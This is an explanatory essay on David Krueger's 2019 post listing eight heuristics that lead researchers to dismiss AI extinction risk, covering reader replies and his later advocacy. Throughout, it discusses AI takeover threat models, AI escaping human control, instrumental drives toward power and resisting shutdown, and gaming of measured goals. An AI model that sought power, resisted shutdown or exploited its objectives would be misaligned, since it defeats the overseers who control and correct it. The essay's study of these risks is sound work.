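# David Krueger's "A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails"

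## The December 2019 post and its eight heuristics

*A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* is a short post by David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was then finishing a doctorate in Montreal. He published it in December 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep advanced AI systems doing what people want. The post lists eight quick reasons a busy colleague might have for ignoring the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Krueger's central claim is that his colleagues saw no problem partly because they had never looked at the arguments, and that they hadn't looked because the idea seems, at first glance, like one a sensible person can ignore.

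Unlike these colleagues, Krueger took the danger seriously, but he still described the rules they relied on as "powerful and accurate". He now teaches at the University of Montreal, according to his Mila staff profile, *David Scott Krueger*. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* that Krueger has founded Evitable, an organisation that aims to end the race to build superintelligence, and that he considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

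"X-risk" is short for existential risk. In *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* (2019), a companion post on three claims he wanted machine learning researchers to address, Krueger equates it with the risk of human extinction. Many writers use the term more broadly, for any catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Krueger has in mind an AI system that escapes human control, which excludes deliberate misuse of AI by people. The eight heuristics count against what he calls an AI takeover scenario, in which AI systems come to control the future instead of people.

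A heuristic is a quick rule for judging a claim without examining the arguments for it. One example is "Never buy a watch from a man in a car park", though people who follow it will occasionally miss a good watch. A heuristic works as a filter when people use it to decide what deserves their attention rather than what is true.

Krueger warns that a researcher without filters is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous stake pushes someone to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an absurd number of people. Yudkowsky builds the number by repeated exponentiation, and even a far smaller number built in a similar way is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high, each the exponent of the one below.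 The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a minute probability multiplied by that many deaths still outweighs five dollars, so anyone who went strictly by expected value would pay every stranger who made this threat.

Krueger also warns against "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility for attention without enough evidence to justify it. Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov, in *Privileging The Hypothesis*, give the example of a murder in a town of a million people, where a detective with no clues proposes that the police consider one particular resident. Even though he doesn't say the man did it, he has skipped most of the work, because narrowing a million residents to one takes about twenty halvings of the list, while choosing between two suspects takes only one. On this view, someone who asks people to "just consider" extinction by AI, out of all imaginable disasters,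 already needs a good deal of evidence.

### How Krueger came to write it

Krueger told the story himself in 2026, and most of the details rely on his memory. He joined the deep learning group at the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was still a small field, and Montreal was one of its centres. He was already worried about extinction from AI. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons for calm, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Mostly they hadn't, though he met a few who welcomed being replaced. Krueger (2023) describes the same starting point in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist. He knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, and he assumed that researchers had some answer to them.

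People began discussing the subject openly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Bostrom argued that machines could become vastly more intelligent than people and would then probably wipe them out, and the press covered a simplified version of his argument. Krueger recalls that Yoshua Bengio, a founder of deep learning and one of his supervisors, thought such worries arose because "people read too much science fiction". Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play them down, then sent the broadcast to the group's mailing list with an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit.

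Krueger replied at once by email that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He conceded that nobody had proved that an AI would by default try to maximise its power and survival. He argued only that these might be common intermediate goals for an agent pursuing almost any reward, an idea called instrumental convergence. The thread had 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. There were also arguments in person, and Krueger particularly remembered Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent.

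Those 66 replies are somewhat at odds with the claim that researchers never seriously considered the matter, since some of them clearly discussed it in a long email thread in 2014 or soon after. Krueger says they engaged only because the press coverage had put them on the defensive. He may be right, but this is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives. The debate was also narrow, with two people writing nearly half of the replies.

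Bengio's account agrees with Krueger's on the main point. In an interview with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio says that he supervised Krueger's master's degree, and that Krueger was very concerned about these questions but he himself paid them little attention. He says extinction "was not a subject" within machine learning. Krueger stayed on for his doctorate under Bengio's colleague Aaron Courville.

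By about 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. In *Diary of a doomer*, Krueger (2026) describes a typical conversation at a conference. A stranger would ask what he worked on, and he would say that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would call that cool and mention a project in computer vision. When Krueger asked whether the stranger worried about AI destroying the world, the answer was roughly "not really". By the time he wrote the companion post, he estimated that he had spent between 100 and 400 hours discussing AI x-risk with machine learning researchers. The list of heuristics is his attempt to describe what he kept encountering. He said in a comment under the post that he published it quickly so that he could link to it from the companion post.

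### Why a good researcher might not listen

Krueger reasons that nobody has time to examine every claim, so people have to use heuristics to decide which ones to examine. Studying each claim on its merits first would take the time they are trying to save. The case for AI x-risk fails many heuristics that work well elsewhere, so at first glance its proponents look like flat-earthers.

An invented example shows how reasonable it can be to dismiss claims using crude rules. Suppose a researcher hears a hundred alarming claims a year and needs ten hours to investigate each one properly. Investigating them all would take a thousand hours, about half a working year. Suppose only two of the claims deserve the effort, and a few crude rules eliminate 95 of the 98 bad claims and one of the two good ones. The researcher now spends forty hours and finds one good claim. The rules are excellent by any ordinary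 standard, but they also eliminate half of what was worth finding, and the researcher will probably never learn of it because nobody reviews the rejected claims.

If a researcher accepts an advocate's argument that extinction is bad enough to justify spending ten hours on the case, whatever the heuristics suggest, they will have to do the same for anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe. This is the problem known as Pascal's mugging. According to Krueger's companion post, his colleagues commonly saw the case this way, and put the chance of an AI takeover at "0+epsilon", or barely above zero. If that estimate was right, they were right to dismiss the case, but they hadn't investigated the estimate. An argument with large stakes is a mugging only if the probability is also tiny, and a one-in-ten chance of disaster is a serious risk. So the filter depends on a probability that the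 person using it has guessed.

Krueger writes that researchers should not refuse to consider the case when someone they respect or know personally presents it well. He is "ambivalent" about whether they have any obligation to consider it if they have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk, so he does not fully excuse them even then. He doesn't explain why he draws the line there, but a plausible reason is that a trusted colleague who has looked into a claim and become worried has already done some of the vetting. Spending ten hours on the claim is then more likely to be worthwhile than it would be on a stranger's word.

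By that standard, Bengio's inattention is harder to excuse than the headline reader's, because one of his own students was making the argument to him. Bengio doesn't really try to excuse it. He told Lovely that he had thought the danger very distant and, like many others, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". Such discomfort is separate from the heuristics, and would keep a person from looking even if the case passed all of them. Krueger was never quite satisfied with the charitable explanation. In the 2019 post he admits that he finds it hard to see how anyone avoids thinking about the consequences of superhuman AI, then puts this down to his own distractible curiosity. He was blunter in New Scientist in 2023, where he called the main reasons for his colleagues' calm cultural and historical. After several rounds of hype that came to nothing, he said, most AI researchers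 had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded.

### The eight heuristics

Krueger wrote the items in the voice of someone who has barely encountered the subject, so they exaggerate, and several contain claims he knew to be false. He said in a comment that he should rephrase them because they read more like assertions than rules. Rephrasing them as rules is easy and helps show why people rely on them.

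"Outsiders not experts" is the rule that an alarm deserves less credit when only people outside the field are raising it. Krueger's imagined speaker names Musk, Stephen Hawking and the talkative crazy guy in the next seat on the bus. Physicists apply the same rule when they throw away unsolicited designs for perpetual motion machines unread, and they lose nothing by doing so. But by 2019 it was not true that only outsiders were raising the alarm about AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's main textbook, had been speaking publicly about the danger since 2013. Yet, as Krueger recalls, the deep learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition that preceded machine learning. People who apply this rule also decide who counts as an expert, so they can keep their conclusion by excluding experts who disagree with it.

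The heuristic "Ludditism has a poor track record" refers to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. The argument is that people have predicted disaster from every new technology and the world then got better, so the next such prediction deserves less weight. For example, before the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, critics warned of damaged babies, but millions of ordinary children have since been born this way. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a later essay, explains the underlying intuition. Human progress has continued through many kinds of disaster, and an existential catastrophe would break that trend, so the long run of progress looks like evidence that no such catastrophe is coming.

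Krueger added the third item, "No concrete threat model", after he had published the list. A threat model is a concrete, step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. The heuristic is that a danger is much less likely to happen if the person raising it cannot explain how it would. A car mechanic, for example, will inspect a car if the customer reports a grinding noise when she brakes, but not if she just has a bad feeling about it. The speaker on Krueger's list has heard of the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them, and asks whether that is the best anyone can do. The question is a fair one to put to an advocate, because the paperclip story was meant to illustrate how a harmless-sounding goal could end badly, and it leaves out most of the steps by which a particular system would get from a laboratory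 to control of the world.

"It's straight out of science fiction" is a rule about where an idea comes from. Screenwriters choose premises to entertain, with little regard for what a technology can really do, so a fear that people picked up from films is probably a poor guide. For example, a human body floats in quicksand because it is less dense, but films have taught generations that quicksand swallows people whole. Bengio's remark about people reading too much science fiction is this heuristic almost word for word. The speaker on the list goes further and mistakenly claims that Hollywood, not AI researchers, came up with the concern. In his New Scientist piece, Krueger points to Alan Turing, one of the founders of computing, who expected machines to take control.

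According to the heuristic "It's not empirically testable", no observation could show the belief in AI x-risk to be false, so it is a matter of faith, and such beliefs have a bad record of matching reality. A psychic whose powers fade whenever a sceptic is in the room makes a claim of this kind, and nobody needs to investigate it further because no investigation could test it. Krueger partly concedes the objection, writing in 2023 that no safe experiment can definitively settle whether an AI system will kill everyone. But the claim about AI, unlike the psychic's, makes a definite prediction. It is hard to test because nobody could use the result if a test confirmed it.

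Someone who finds the idea "just too extreme" is applying a general rule that extreme predictions mostly fail. When extreme changes do happen, they tend to be ones nobody foresaw, and when a dramatic prediction is partly right, the outcome is usually less dramatic than predicted. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* offers a reason to doubt even carefully reasoned forecasts. Very good theories have had a mixed record throughout history, so a strong technical argument for danger may be enough to make the danger worth considering and still have a decent chance of being wrong.

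"It has no grounding in my personal experience" is the heuristic most specific to working AI researchers. Krueger's speaker trains AI systems for a living and finds them "dumb as doorknobs", which in 2019 was a fair report of what many researchers saw. Such experience can justify dismissing a claim even without a theory of why it is wrong. But the speaker also doubts that a machine could outwit the person who controls its hardware, and that this could happen within a few years. Experience with weak systems can't support either doubt. The case for AI x-risk also never depended on short timelines, and in the companion post Krueger lists the belief that it does among his colleagues' misunderstandings.

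The last heuristic is "It's too far off". The argument is that the future is hard to predict and future AI systems will surprise everyone, so work on their problems should wait until people can see what the problems are. New parents apply the same rule when they put off choosing their baby's university course. This was also the respectable position in the field for years. Andrew Ng, another prominent deep learning researcher, compared worrying about the danger to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Bengio says he used to ask himself what anyone could do about something so distant. A person can accept that AI may one day kill everyone and still apply this heuristic, because it concerns when to start work. It also relies on the third item, since the speaker proposes waiting for a more specific threat.

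Krueger closes with a warning about the exaggerated voice he has been using, which some readers took for mockery. He writes that many of these reactions indicate significant misunderstandings of what people working on AI x-risk believe, and that some are factually wrong. His example is that a number of experts had already voiced concern, and a significant portion of the research community seemed to find the concern at least somewhat plausible and important. The exaggeration also muddles the word "good" in the title, because a heuristic can be good while the person using it has the facts wrong. It is sensible to distrust alarms that come only from outsiders, but it was a mistake to believe in 2019 that only outsiders were alarmed, and a researcher who had seen only headlines could not have noticed the mistake.

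The eight heuristics do not include distrust of insular communities, which people often raise in this debate. The reasoning is that a small circle of people who read the same websites and share a private vocabulary will tend to confirm one another's beliefs, so their agreement should count for less. Krueger describes meeting this attitude in *Diary of a doomer*, where he says polite strangers at conferences treated him as if he were in a cult and changed the subject to avoid hearing about his "wacky beliefs". He called the list incomplete and asked readers for suggestions.

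## Whether the heuristics count as evidence: replies to the post

Krueger offered his heuristics as a way to decide which claims deserve a hearing. Readers disagreed about whether they are also evidence against AI x-risk. Some saw the heuristics only as filters, to set aside after examining the arguments. Others thought they gave a reason to believe that the risk is low. Still others complained that several items were straw men, worded too badly to serve as filters or as evidence.

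### Six heuristics that survived the arguments

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made the clearest case for treating the heuristics as evidence. According to the podcast TalkRL, he was the editor and main contributor of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. A contributor called Flo wrote the newsletter's summary of *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, which also appears as a comment under the post. Flo mostly took the heuristics as filters and wrote that criticism helps far more when it comes from people who have engaged with the arguments. Shah had engaged with them, but he still found six of the eight heuristics "quite compelling" and wrote that they made him "distinctly more skeptical of AI risk". They were the poor record of technological doomsayers, the lack of a concrete threat model, the impossibility of testing the claim,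 its extremity, its poor fit with his experience of existing AI systems, and its distance in time.

He left out "Outsiders not experts" and "It's straight out of science fiction". He gave no reason, but those two items have the plainest factual errors, which someone who worked in the field would have noticed.

Shah was sceptical, but he did not dismiss the risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded four months before Krueger's post, he made an "extremely rough" guess of 90 percent that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more about it. That leaves about a 10 percent chance that it would, far above the "0+epsilon" that Krueger heard from colleagues. Shah now leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people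 across most kinds of intellectual work. In June 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, in an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that he knew of no particularly compelling argument for expecting disaster by default, but he thought the arguments made disaster plausible enough to justify a significant effort to avert it.

### Straw men and a better version of one of them

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Krueger's post, who claimed to be one of the more senior AGI safety researchers, called some of the items "intentional strawmen". The commenter argued that Krueger plainly didn't believe that no insiders were worried, so there was no point in listing this as a good heuristic, and said posts like it made them less willing to join the discussion at all. According to another comment, both camps would leave satisfied, because people who worry about AI would see how bad the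 objections looked, while sceptics would think of better versions and feel vindicated. The person who copied the post to the forum shared the annoyance at the word "good", but replied that even the straw men captured beliefs many people hold.

That seems to be a sound defence of the list as a description of Krueger's colleagues. It doesn't help anyone who wants to use the list as evidence, since we can't learn anything about AI from a false premise.

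One commenter showed what a fairer treatment might look like by splitting "It's not empirically testable" into two claims. The first is that people do better work when they get quick feedback, which a project aimed at a single future event, with no clear theory behind it, can't provide. This concern kept the commenter out of AGI safety for years, and it still seemed a major difficulty after they changed their mind about joining. The second is that people should trust only what someone has verified by experiment. This rule fails for claims about the future and claims that would be ruinously expensive to test. The commenter's example was the advice to put lamb's blood on your door tonight so that your child will be spared. You have to decide whether to follow it before you can find out whether it works, so you need some other way to judge it.

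The point about feedback is a serious reason to doubt that safety research will succeed, but it is no reason to think AI is safe. If anything, a danger is worse when nobody can practise dealing with it.

The longest comment under *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* warned that the wording could mislead readers, because Krueger stated the heuristics as facts and put his caveat at the end. The commenter cited psychological research in which people kept relying on misinformation after a retraction, even when they remembered the retraction well. A specific warning in advance reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and a general warning worked less well. The commenter expected only slight harm with such an informed audience, but suggested moving the caveat above the list, putting the items in quotation marks or starting them with "Some people may believe", and changing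 the title to "A list of heuristics that suggest the case for AI x-risk is weak". They also agreed that several of the heuristics were good and should probably make people somewhat less concerned.

The same commenter singled out as false the claim that Hollywood had invented the worry, citing a 1959 remark by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good thought an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

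Good's remark settles who had the idea, but it doesn't directly answer a subtler argument from science fiction. The later essay that tried to formalise the "ridiculous" argument argues that people mostly hear of an idea either because it is sound or because it makes a good story. So among the ideas they hear of, the ones that make good stories will be wrong more often than the rest. This is a sound statistical point, though it applies best to someone who has only met the idea in films. A researcher who met it in the work of a mathematician like Good knows that it also spread outside fiction.

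### What readers wanted to add

One reader proposed a motive for dismissing the case: "AI being x-risky makes me the bad guy." Researchers get income, status and much of their sense of self from their work, so dismissing the argument is easier than accepting that the work is dangerous. Someone replied that this didn't belong on a list of *good* heuristics. The reply is right, because the researcher would feel just as uncomfortable if the argument were wrong. The discomfort therefore can't help to tell a true claim from a false one, and the same test is useful for judging the other items.

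Another suggestion was that worrying about AI x-risk is weird. People can voice only a few strange opinions before others stop taking them seriously, and many would rather not make AI one of them. This explains why people stay silent about the risk better than it explains why they don't believe in it, since a researcher might privately think the danger quite likely and still decide that talking about it would hurt their reputation too much.

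A third reader argued that the people making the case couldn't agree on a common set of basic assumptions about computation, grounded in physics, and that this was enough to justify scepticism about any particular model of the risk. This argument does bear on the truth, because models that contradict one another can't all be right. But it limits confidence in each model separately, and the risk could still be worth investigating, just as an engineer given ten incompatible accounts of how a bridge might collapse would still want to inspect the bridge.

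### How much a failed heuristic proves

An invented example shows how a heuristic can be an excellent filter and still be weak evidence. Suppose people make 1,010 alarming claims, of which 10 are sound, and a heuristic sorts them like this:

| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound claims | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Sound claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| All claims | 986 | 24 | 1,010 |

The heuristic works well as a filter, since it leaves only 24 claims to investigate and one in six of those is sound. But rejection makes a claim only slightly less likely to be sound. The chance falls from 10 in 1,010, or about 1.0 percent, to 6 in 986, or about 0.6 percent.

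The change is small because the heuristic rejects 60 percent of the sound claims as well as 98 percent of the unsound ones. A rejection therefore multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. If the heuristic rejected only one of the ten sound claims, the odds would fall almost tenfold, and a rejection would be strong evidence. Much of the disagreement over Krueger's list therefore depends on how often each heuristic rejects claims that later prove true, which nobody in these discussions had counted.

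A sceptic can multiply the odds by 0.61 once for each heuristic only if the heuristics are independent. This means that, among sound claims and unsound claims separately, failing one heuristic doesn't make a claim more likely to fail another. The case for AI x-risk fails eight heuristics, so multiplying for all of them would cut its odds about fiftyfold, from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 5,000.

Several of Krueger's items follow from the single fact that the worry concerns machines nobody has built yet. That fact largely explains why the claim is hard to test, why researchers have no personal experience to support it, why advocates struggle to give details and why it resembles science fiction. Anyone who already knows this fact learns little from hearing each of its consequences.

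In the invented example, a second heuristic adds evidence only if it distinguishes among the 986 claims that the first one rejected. Suppose it also rejects 975 of the 980 unsound claims and 5 of the 6 sound ones. The chance that a doubly rejected claim is sound then falls from 0.6 percent to 0.5 percent. If it rejects all 986, the chance stays at 0.6 percent. Eight heuristics that overlap completely therefore provide no more evidence than one. Krueger's eight probably overlap only partly, since the record of past alarms, for example, differs from the lack of a test.

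Readers can double-count people's opinions just as they can double-count heuristics. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer. A radiologist who reported every scan as clear without looking would be right 99.5 percent of the time but would miss every cancer. A second opinion from a colleague with the same habit would add no information, though it might reassure the patient further. If Krueger's colleagues were calm because the danger sounded far off and like science fiction, their calm wasn't further evidence. A listener who trusted it because they were experts would be counting the same heuristics again.

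### Past false alarms and speculative arguments

Anyone who cites the poor record of Luddites is making a claim about frequency, which should be possible to check. But people often mention only one alarm that came to nothing. A single case shows very little, especially when it was picked to make the point, and an opponent can always reply with a warning that was wrongly ignored. For example, a British factory inspector reported in 1898 that asbestos dust harmed workers, and Britain didn't ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. To learn anything from history, one would need to know how common false alarms are compared with wrongly ignored warnings.

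Even a complete list would be difficult to score, because a warning that people acted on can be mistaken for a false alarm. Governments began phasing out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after scientists warned about them, and the worst of the predicted harm never came.

The essay on the "ridiculous" argument relies on the long trend of human progress instead of on individual cases. Over about 12,000 years, the total value of what humans consume has risen along a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The essay's author concedes that the horizontal axis measures the time remaining until 2047. The line has no value for 2047 or any later year, so it can't show that things will go on as before. One reader objected more generally that no civilisation can look back on its own extinction, so everyone alive to check the record will find that humanity has survived so far,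 whether the danger was small or they were lucky.

Other readers of that essay argued that heuristics should mostly stop mattering once someone has studied the technical case. A used car's mileage is a fair guide to its engine's condition, but a mechanic who has taken the engine apart can ignore the mileage. On this view, Shah should have dropped most of his six heuristics when he learned the arguments.

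The sceptic's best answer is that nobody can test the case for AI x-risk directly. In 2019 it was largely a chain of plausible steps about machines that didn't exist, so reading it closely would show whether it was persuasive, but not whether it was true. The essay gives the example of Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse, which probably seemed strong and intuitive to people at the time. When an argument is this speculative, the record of similar arguments may be a better guide than how convincing the reader finds it.

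The essay estimated that Yudkowsky's account of AI progress, taken at face value, implied a risk of about 99 percent, then reduced this to about 60 percent because theories fail in unexpected ways. Of those 60 points, 20 were for the possibility that Yudkowsky was right, and 40 were for the possibility that he was wrong but AI caused an existential catastrophe for some other reason. Other people would choose very different numbers, but the breakdown illustrates why refuting one theory of how AI goes wrong doesn't show that AI will go well.

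### Distrust of a close-knit group

Krueger's eight heuristics omit the objection to insular communities, whose best-known statement came three years before his post in Maciej Cegłowski's *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb. Cegłowski, who took his title from Bostrom's book, distinguishes engaging with an argument on its merits (the inside view) from looking at who is making it and how they behave (the outside view). He imagines visitors in funny robes who come to the door with an unanswerable case that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener taking the inside view would join them, while one taking the outside view would notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult.

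Cegłowski also offers inside-view arguments. One is that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, couldn't persuade a cat to get into a carrier. But he thinks people should hesitate even if they find the case for danger convincing. He cites the essayist Scott Alexander, who as a young man read several crackpot histories and found each completely convincing. They contradicted one another, so Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was no guide to the truth. Cegłowski sees the same danger in AI risk, which he calls "string theory for computer programmers" and a form of religion, with a god and a promise of immortality. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the religion comparison approvingly almost ten years later.

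A close-knit group's agreement deserves less weight, for the same reason that overlapping heuristics do. But discounting that agreement only removes a reason to believe the group. To treat the group's strangeness as evidence that it is wrong, we would need to know how often odd, close-knit groups turn out to be right. The German amateurs who founded a society for space travel in 1927 were a small circle of enthusiasts with links to science fiction films, and they were right about rockets. One example can't show how often such groups are right, and the same limit applies to examples of false alarms.

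Much of Cegłowski's outside case is about how believing in superintelligence affects people. He argues that it makes them grandiose and encourages rich men to see themselves as heroes who must save the world. That may be a good reason to keep such people away from power, but a true belief could have the same effect on them, so the effect doesn't show that the belief is false.

Cegłowski opens with a fear that would have failed several of Krueger's heuristics. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea was extreme, it had no precedent, and nobody could safely test it. Cegłowski calls it "a legitimate concern". The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety, and could trust the result because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. He thinks our understanding of the mind is closer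 to seventeenth-century alchemy. If so, people who predict disaster from AI should be less confident than they often are, but nobody can do the calculation that would show AI is safe.

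## How Krueger tried to get past the heuristics, 2019 to 2026

In *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk*, the companion post to the list, Krueger worked out what to say to colleagues who had dismissed the case. He began with why he thought they disagreed. Some misunderstood the claims, for instance by thinking the case depended on AI improving very suddenly. Some didn't know the basic arguments, such as instrumental convergence. Others differed philosophically. They didn't feel able or obliged to reason with probabilities and expected value, gave little weight to future lives, or assumed that present problems must always come before hypothetical ones. Krueger also suspected that researchers didn't know how many of their peers were worried. He saw an "outright rejection" underlying all this, which his list of heuristics was meant to explain.

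Correcting a misunderstanding or sharing a reading list won't do much for someone who thinks expected-value reasoning about the far future is worthless. So it matters how common each problem was, and Krueger had only his impressions. He may also have been tempted to blame ignorance, since he was explaining why other people disagreed with him.

### Three claims and three listeners

Krueger wanted to focus discussion on three claims. The first is that developing advanced AI raises the risk of human extinction by a non-trivial amount, "e.g. 1%". The second is that reducing this risk requires people to learn how to build safe systems, how to know they have done so, and how to stop anyone from building unsafe ones. The third is that this work is an ethical priority, because the stakes are high, few people are doing it, and the problem is hard but not hopeless.

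He gives three brief reasons for the claim about extinction. The first is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. When English hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some left patients waiting in ambulances so that the clock wouldn't start. A very capable AI might exploit the gap between what its designers measured and what they wanted far more thoroughly than any hospital manager. The second is instrumental goals, the point about power and survival that he had made in the Montreal email thread. The third is that safety can reduce performance. An AI with no internet access can do less harm, but it also can't book a flight, so a company competing for customers is tempted to connect it and trust that it has the right motives.

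The claims are deliberately modest. Krueger had recently stopped mentioning his own estimate of the risk and argued instead from how unpredictable the future is, "with good results". This might work because a colleague who puts the chance of an AI takeover barely above zero is making a very confident prediction about machines nobody has built, and an advocate can question that confidence without defending a forecast of their own. But unpredictability is only a reason not to put the risk at zero, and doesn't show that it is as high as 1 percent. One commenter had expected this argument to backfire, because people who think the future is that uncertain might also doubt that anyone can usefully prepare for it.

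Krueger tried out the claims at an unconference, a meeting where the participants propose and run the sessions. About 30 people expressed interest and three came. The claim about extinction had the least support, and a key obstacle seemed to be that he had no highly plausible concrete scenario. The phrase "ethical priority" alarmed people until he explained that he meant a priority in the same sense as fighting climate change.

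Three listeners can show very little, as Krueger more or less acknowledged. If half of all researchers held some objection, three chosen at random would all hold it one time in eight. These three were also self-selected, since most of the people who had expressed interest didn't come. Still, their complaint about the missing scenario is the same as "No concrete threat model" on his list, and they had chosen to come and listen, so they weren't using it as an excuse to ignore the subject.

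A commenter suggested breaking the claim about extinction into steps: AI could become better than humanity at choosing actions that achieve a goal, and it would be very bad if such an AI pursued a goal that didn't benefit people. This led to a more useful disagreement than one about whether the whole idea sounds plausible. Another reader preferred the new version but doubted that the outcome would be so bad, because other superintelligent AIs might be working on humanity's side.

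Another commenter objected to the figure of 1 percent, writing that even the best forecasters probably can't tell it from 0.1 percent, and that the rest of us can't reliably tell it from 0.00001 percent or 10 percent. The objection has some merit. If a forecaster gives 300 events a 1 percent chance each, about three should happen if the forecaster is right, and probably none if the true chance is 0.1 percent. It therefore takes hundreds of predictions to check whether someone's 1 percent estimates are reliable, and nobody has a record like that for extinction.

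Krueger replied that he meant at least 1 percent, and had given a number only to show what he meant by "non-trivial". Another reader argued that every figure in the commenter's range would justify more safety research. That is doubtful at the bottom of the range. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, but a 0.00001 percent chance amounts to 800, fewer than malaria kills in a day. An advocate can make the smaller figure compelling only by adding the value of all future generations, which starts to look like Pascal's mugging. But the commenter's point is at least as much of a problem for people who dismiss the risk, because anyone who can't tell 0.00001 percent from 10 percent can't justify saying that the chance is barely above zero.

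### From a research agenda to a signed sentence

In June 2020 Krueger tried a different approach with Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) addressed AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and said their primary goal was not to argue that extinction was likely. They described 29 directions for technical research, each with a motivating scenario and a discussion of how the work might do harm. A reader could start on any of them without first deciding how likely extinction was.

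Critch and Krueger also conceded some of what made the heuristics attractive. They agreed that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence, so they had no disagreement on this point with researchers who saw their own models as "dumb as doorknobs". They were concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans couldn't stop. Their argument did not rely on AI reaching human-level intelligence.

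They even used humanity's long record of survival. Laplace's law of succession estimates the chance that something that has never happened will happen on the next trial as 1 in n + 2, where n is the number of trials so far. After 100 centuries without a natural extinction, the rule gives about 1 percent for the next century. Counting the roughly 3,000 centuries our species has existed gives about 0.03 percent. So if humanity dies out this century, people will probably have caused it. The record is much less reassuring about dangers from new technology, because people haven't lived with those for 100 centuries.

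Their scenarios partly supplied a threat model. Developers might fail to realise that a system was prepotent, or that its behaviour was incompatible with human survival, or they might know and deploy it anyway. Critch and Krueger added social conditions that would make this more likely, including a development race and a breakdown in people's ability to discuss the danger. But these are categories of disaster, so they probably wouldn't have satisfied someone who had asked for a plausible story in 2019.

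They quote a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, that complicates Krueger's diagnosis. The median probability given for an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent, far above "0+epsilon", and 48 percent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI. Perhaps worried researchers kept quiet in conversation, or people filling in the questionnaire didn't think hard about the number. Either way, the colleagues who dismissed the idea to Krueger's face may not have been typical of the field.

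By April 2023, Krueger was criticising the field in New Scientist. His piece begins with the White House press secretary, who could not help laughing when a reporter asked about everyone on Earth dying because of AI. He complains that researchers were too quick to dismiss outsiders as ignorant, when the researchers themselves often did not know the arguments. One argument he gives is that humans used their intelligence to outcompete other species for resources, which led to many extinctions, and AI systems could do the same to humans. He also argues that many people would knowingly deploy a system with a 1 percent chance of escaping their control and killing everyone if it had a 99 percent chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful.

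This gamble uses the 1 percent better than the companion post did, because it suggests how risks that individuals accept could add up. If a hundred groups took the gamble independently, the chance that none of them would lose is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. But the example assumes the 1 percent that his listeners had doubted. New Scientist's website ran the piece as *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (2023), with an introductory line that called extinction "more speculative" than concerns such as bias.

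Krueger had much more success the following month with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which he initiated. It calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of deep learning, and Bengio, who had once blamed such worries on science fiction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

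The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the danger seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it, which matters when each person is afraid of being the only one to speak. Krueger later told Canada's Parliament that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. With a joint statement, nobody had to go first. The experts' signatures were also about as direct a reply to "Outsiders not experts" as anyone could make. But the sentence they signed contains no argument, probability or account of how extinction would happen, so it gave little help to a reader who found the idea untestable or too extreme.

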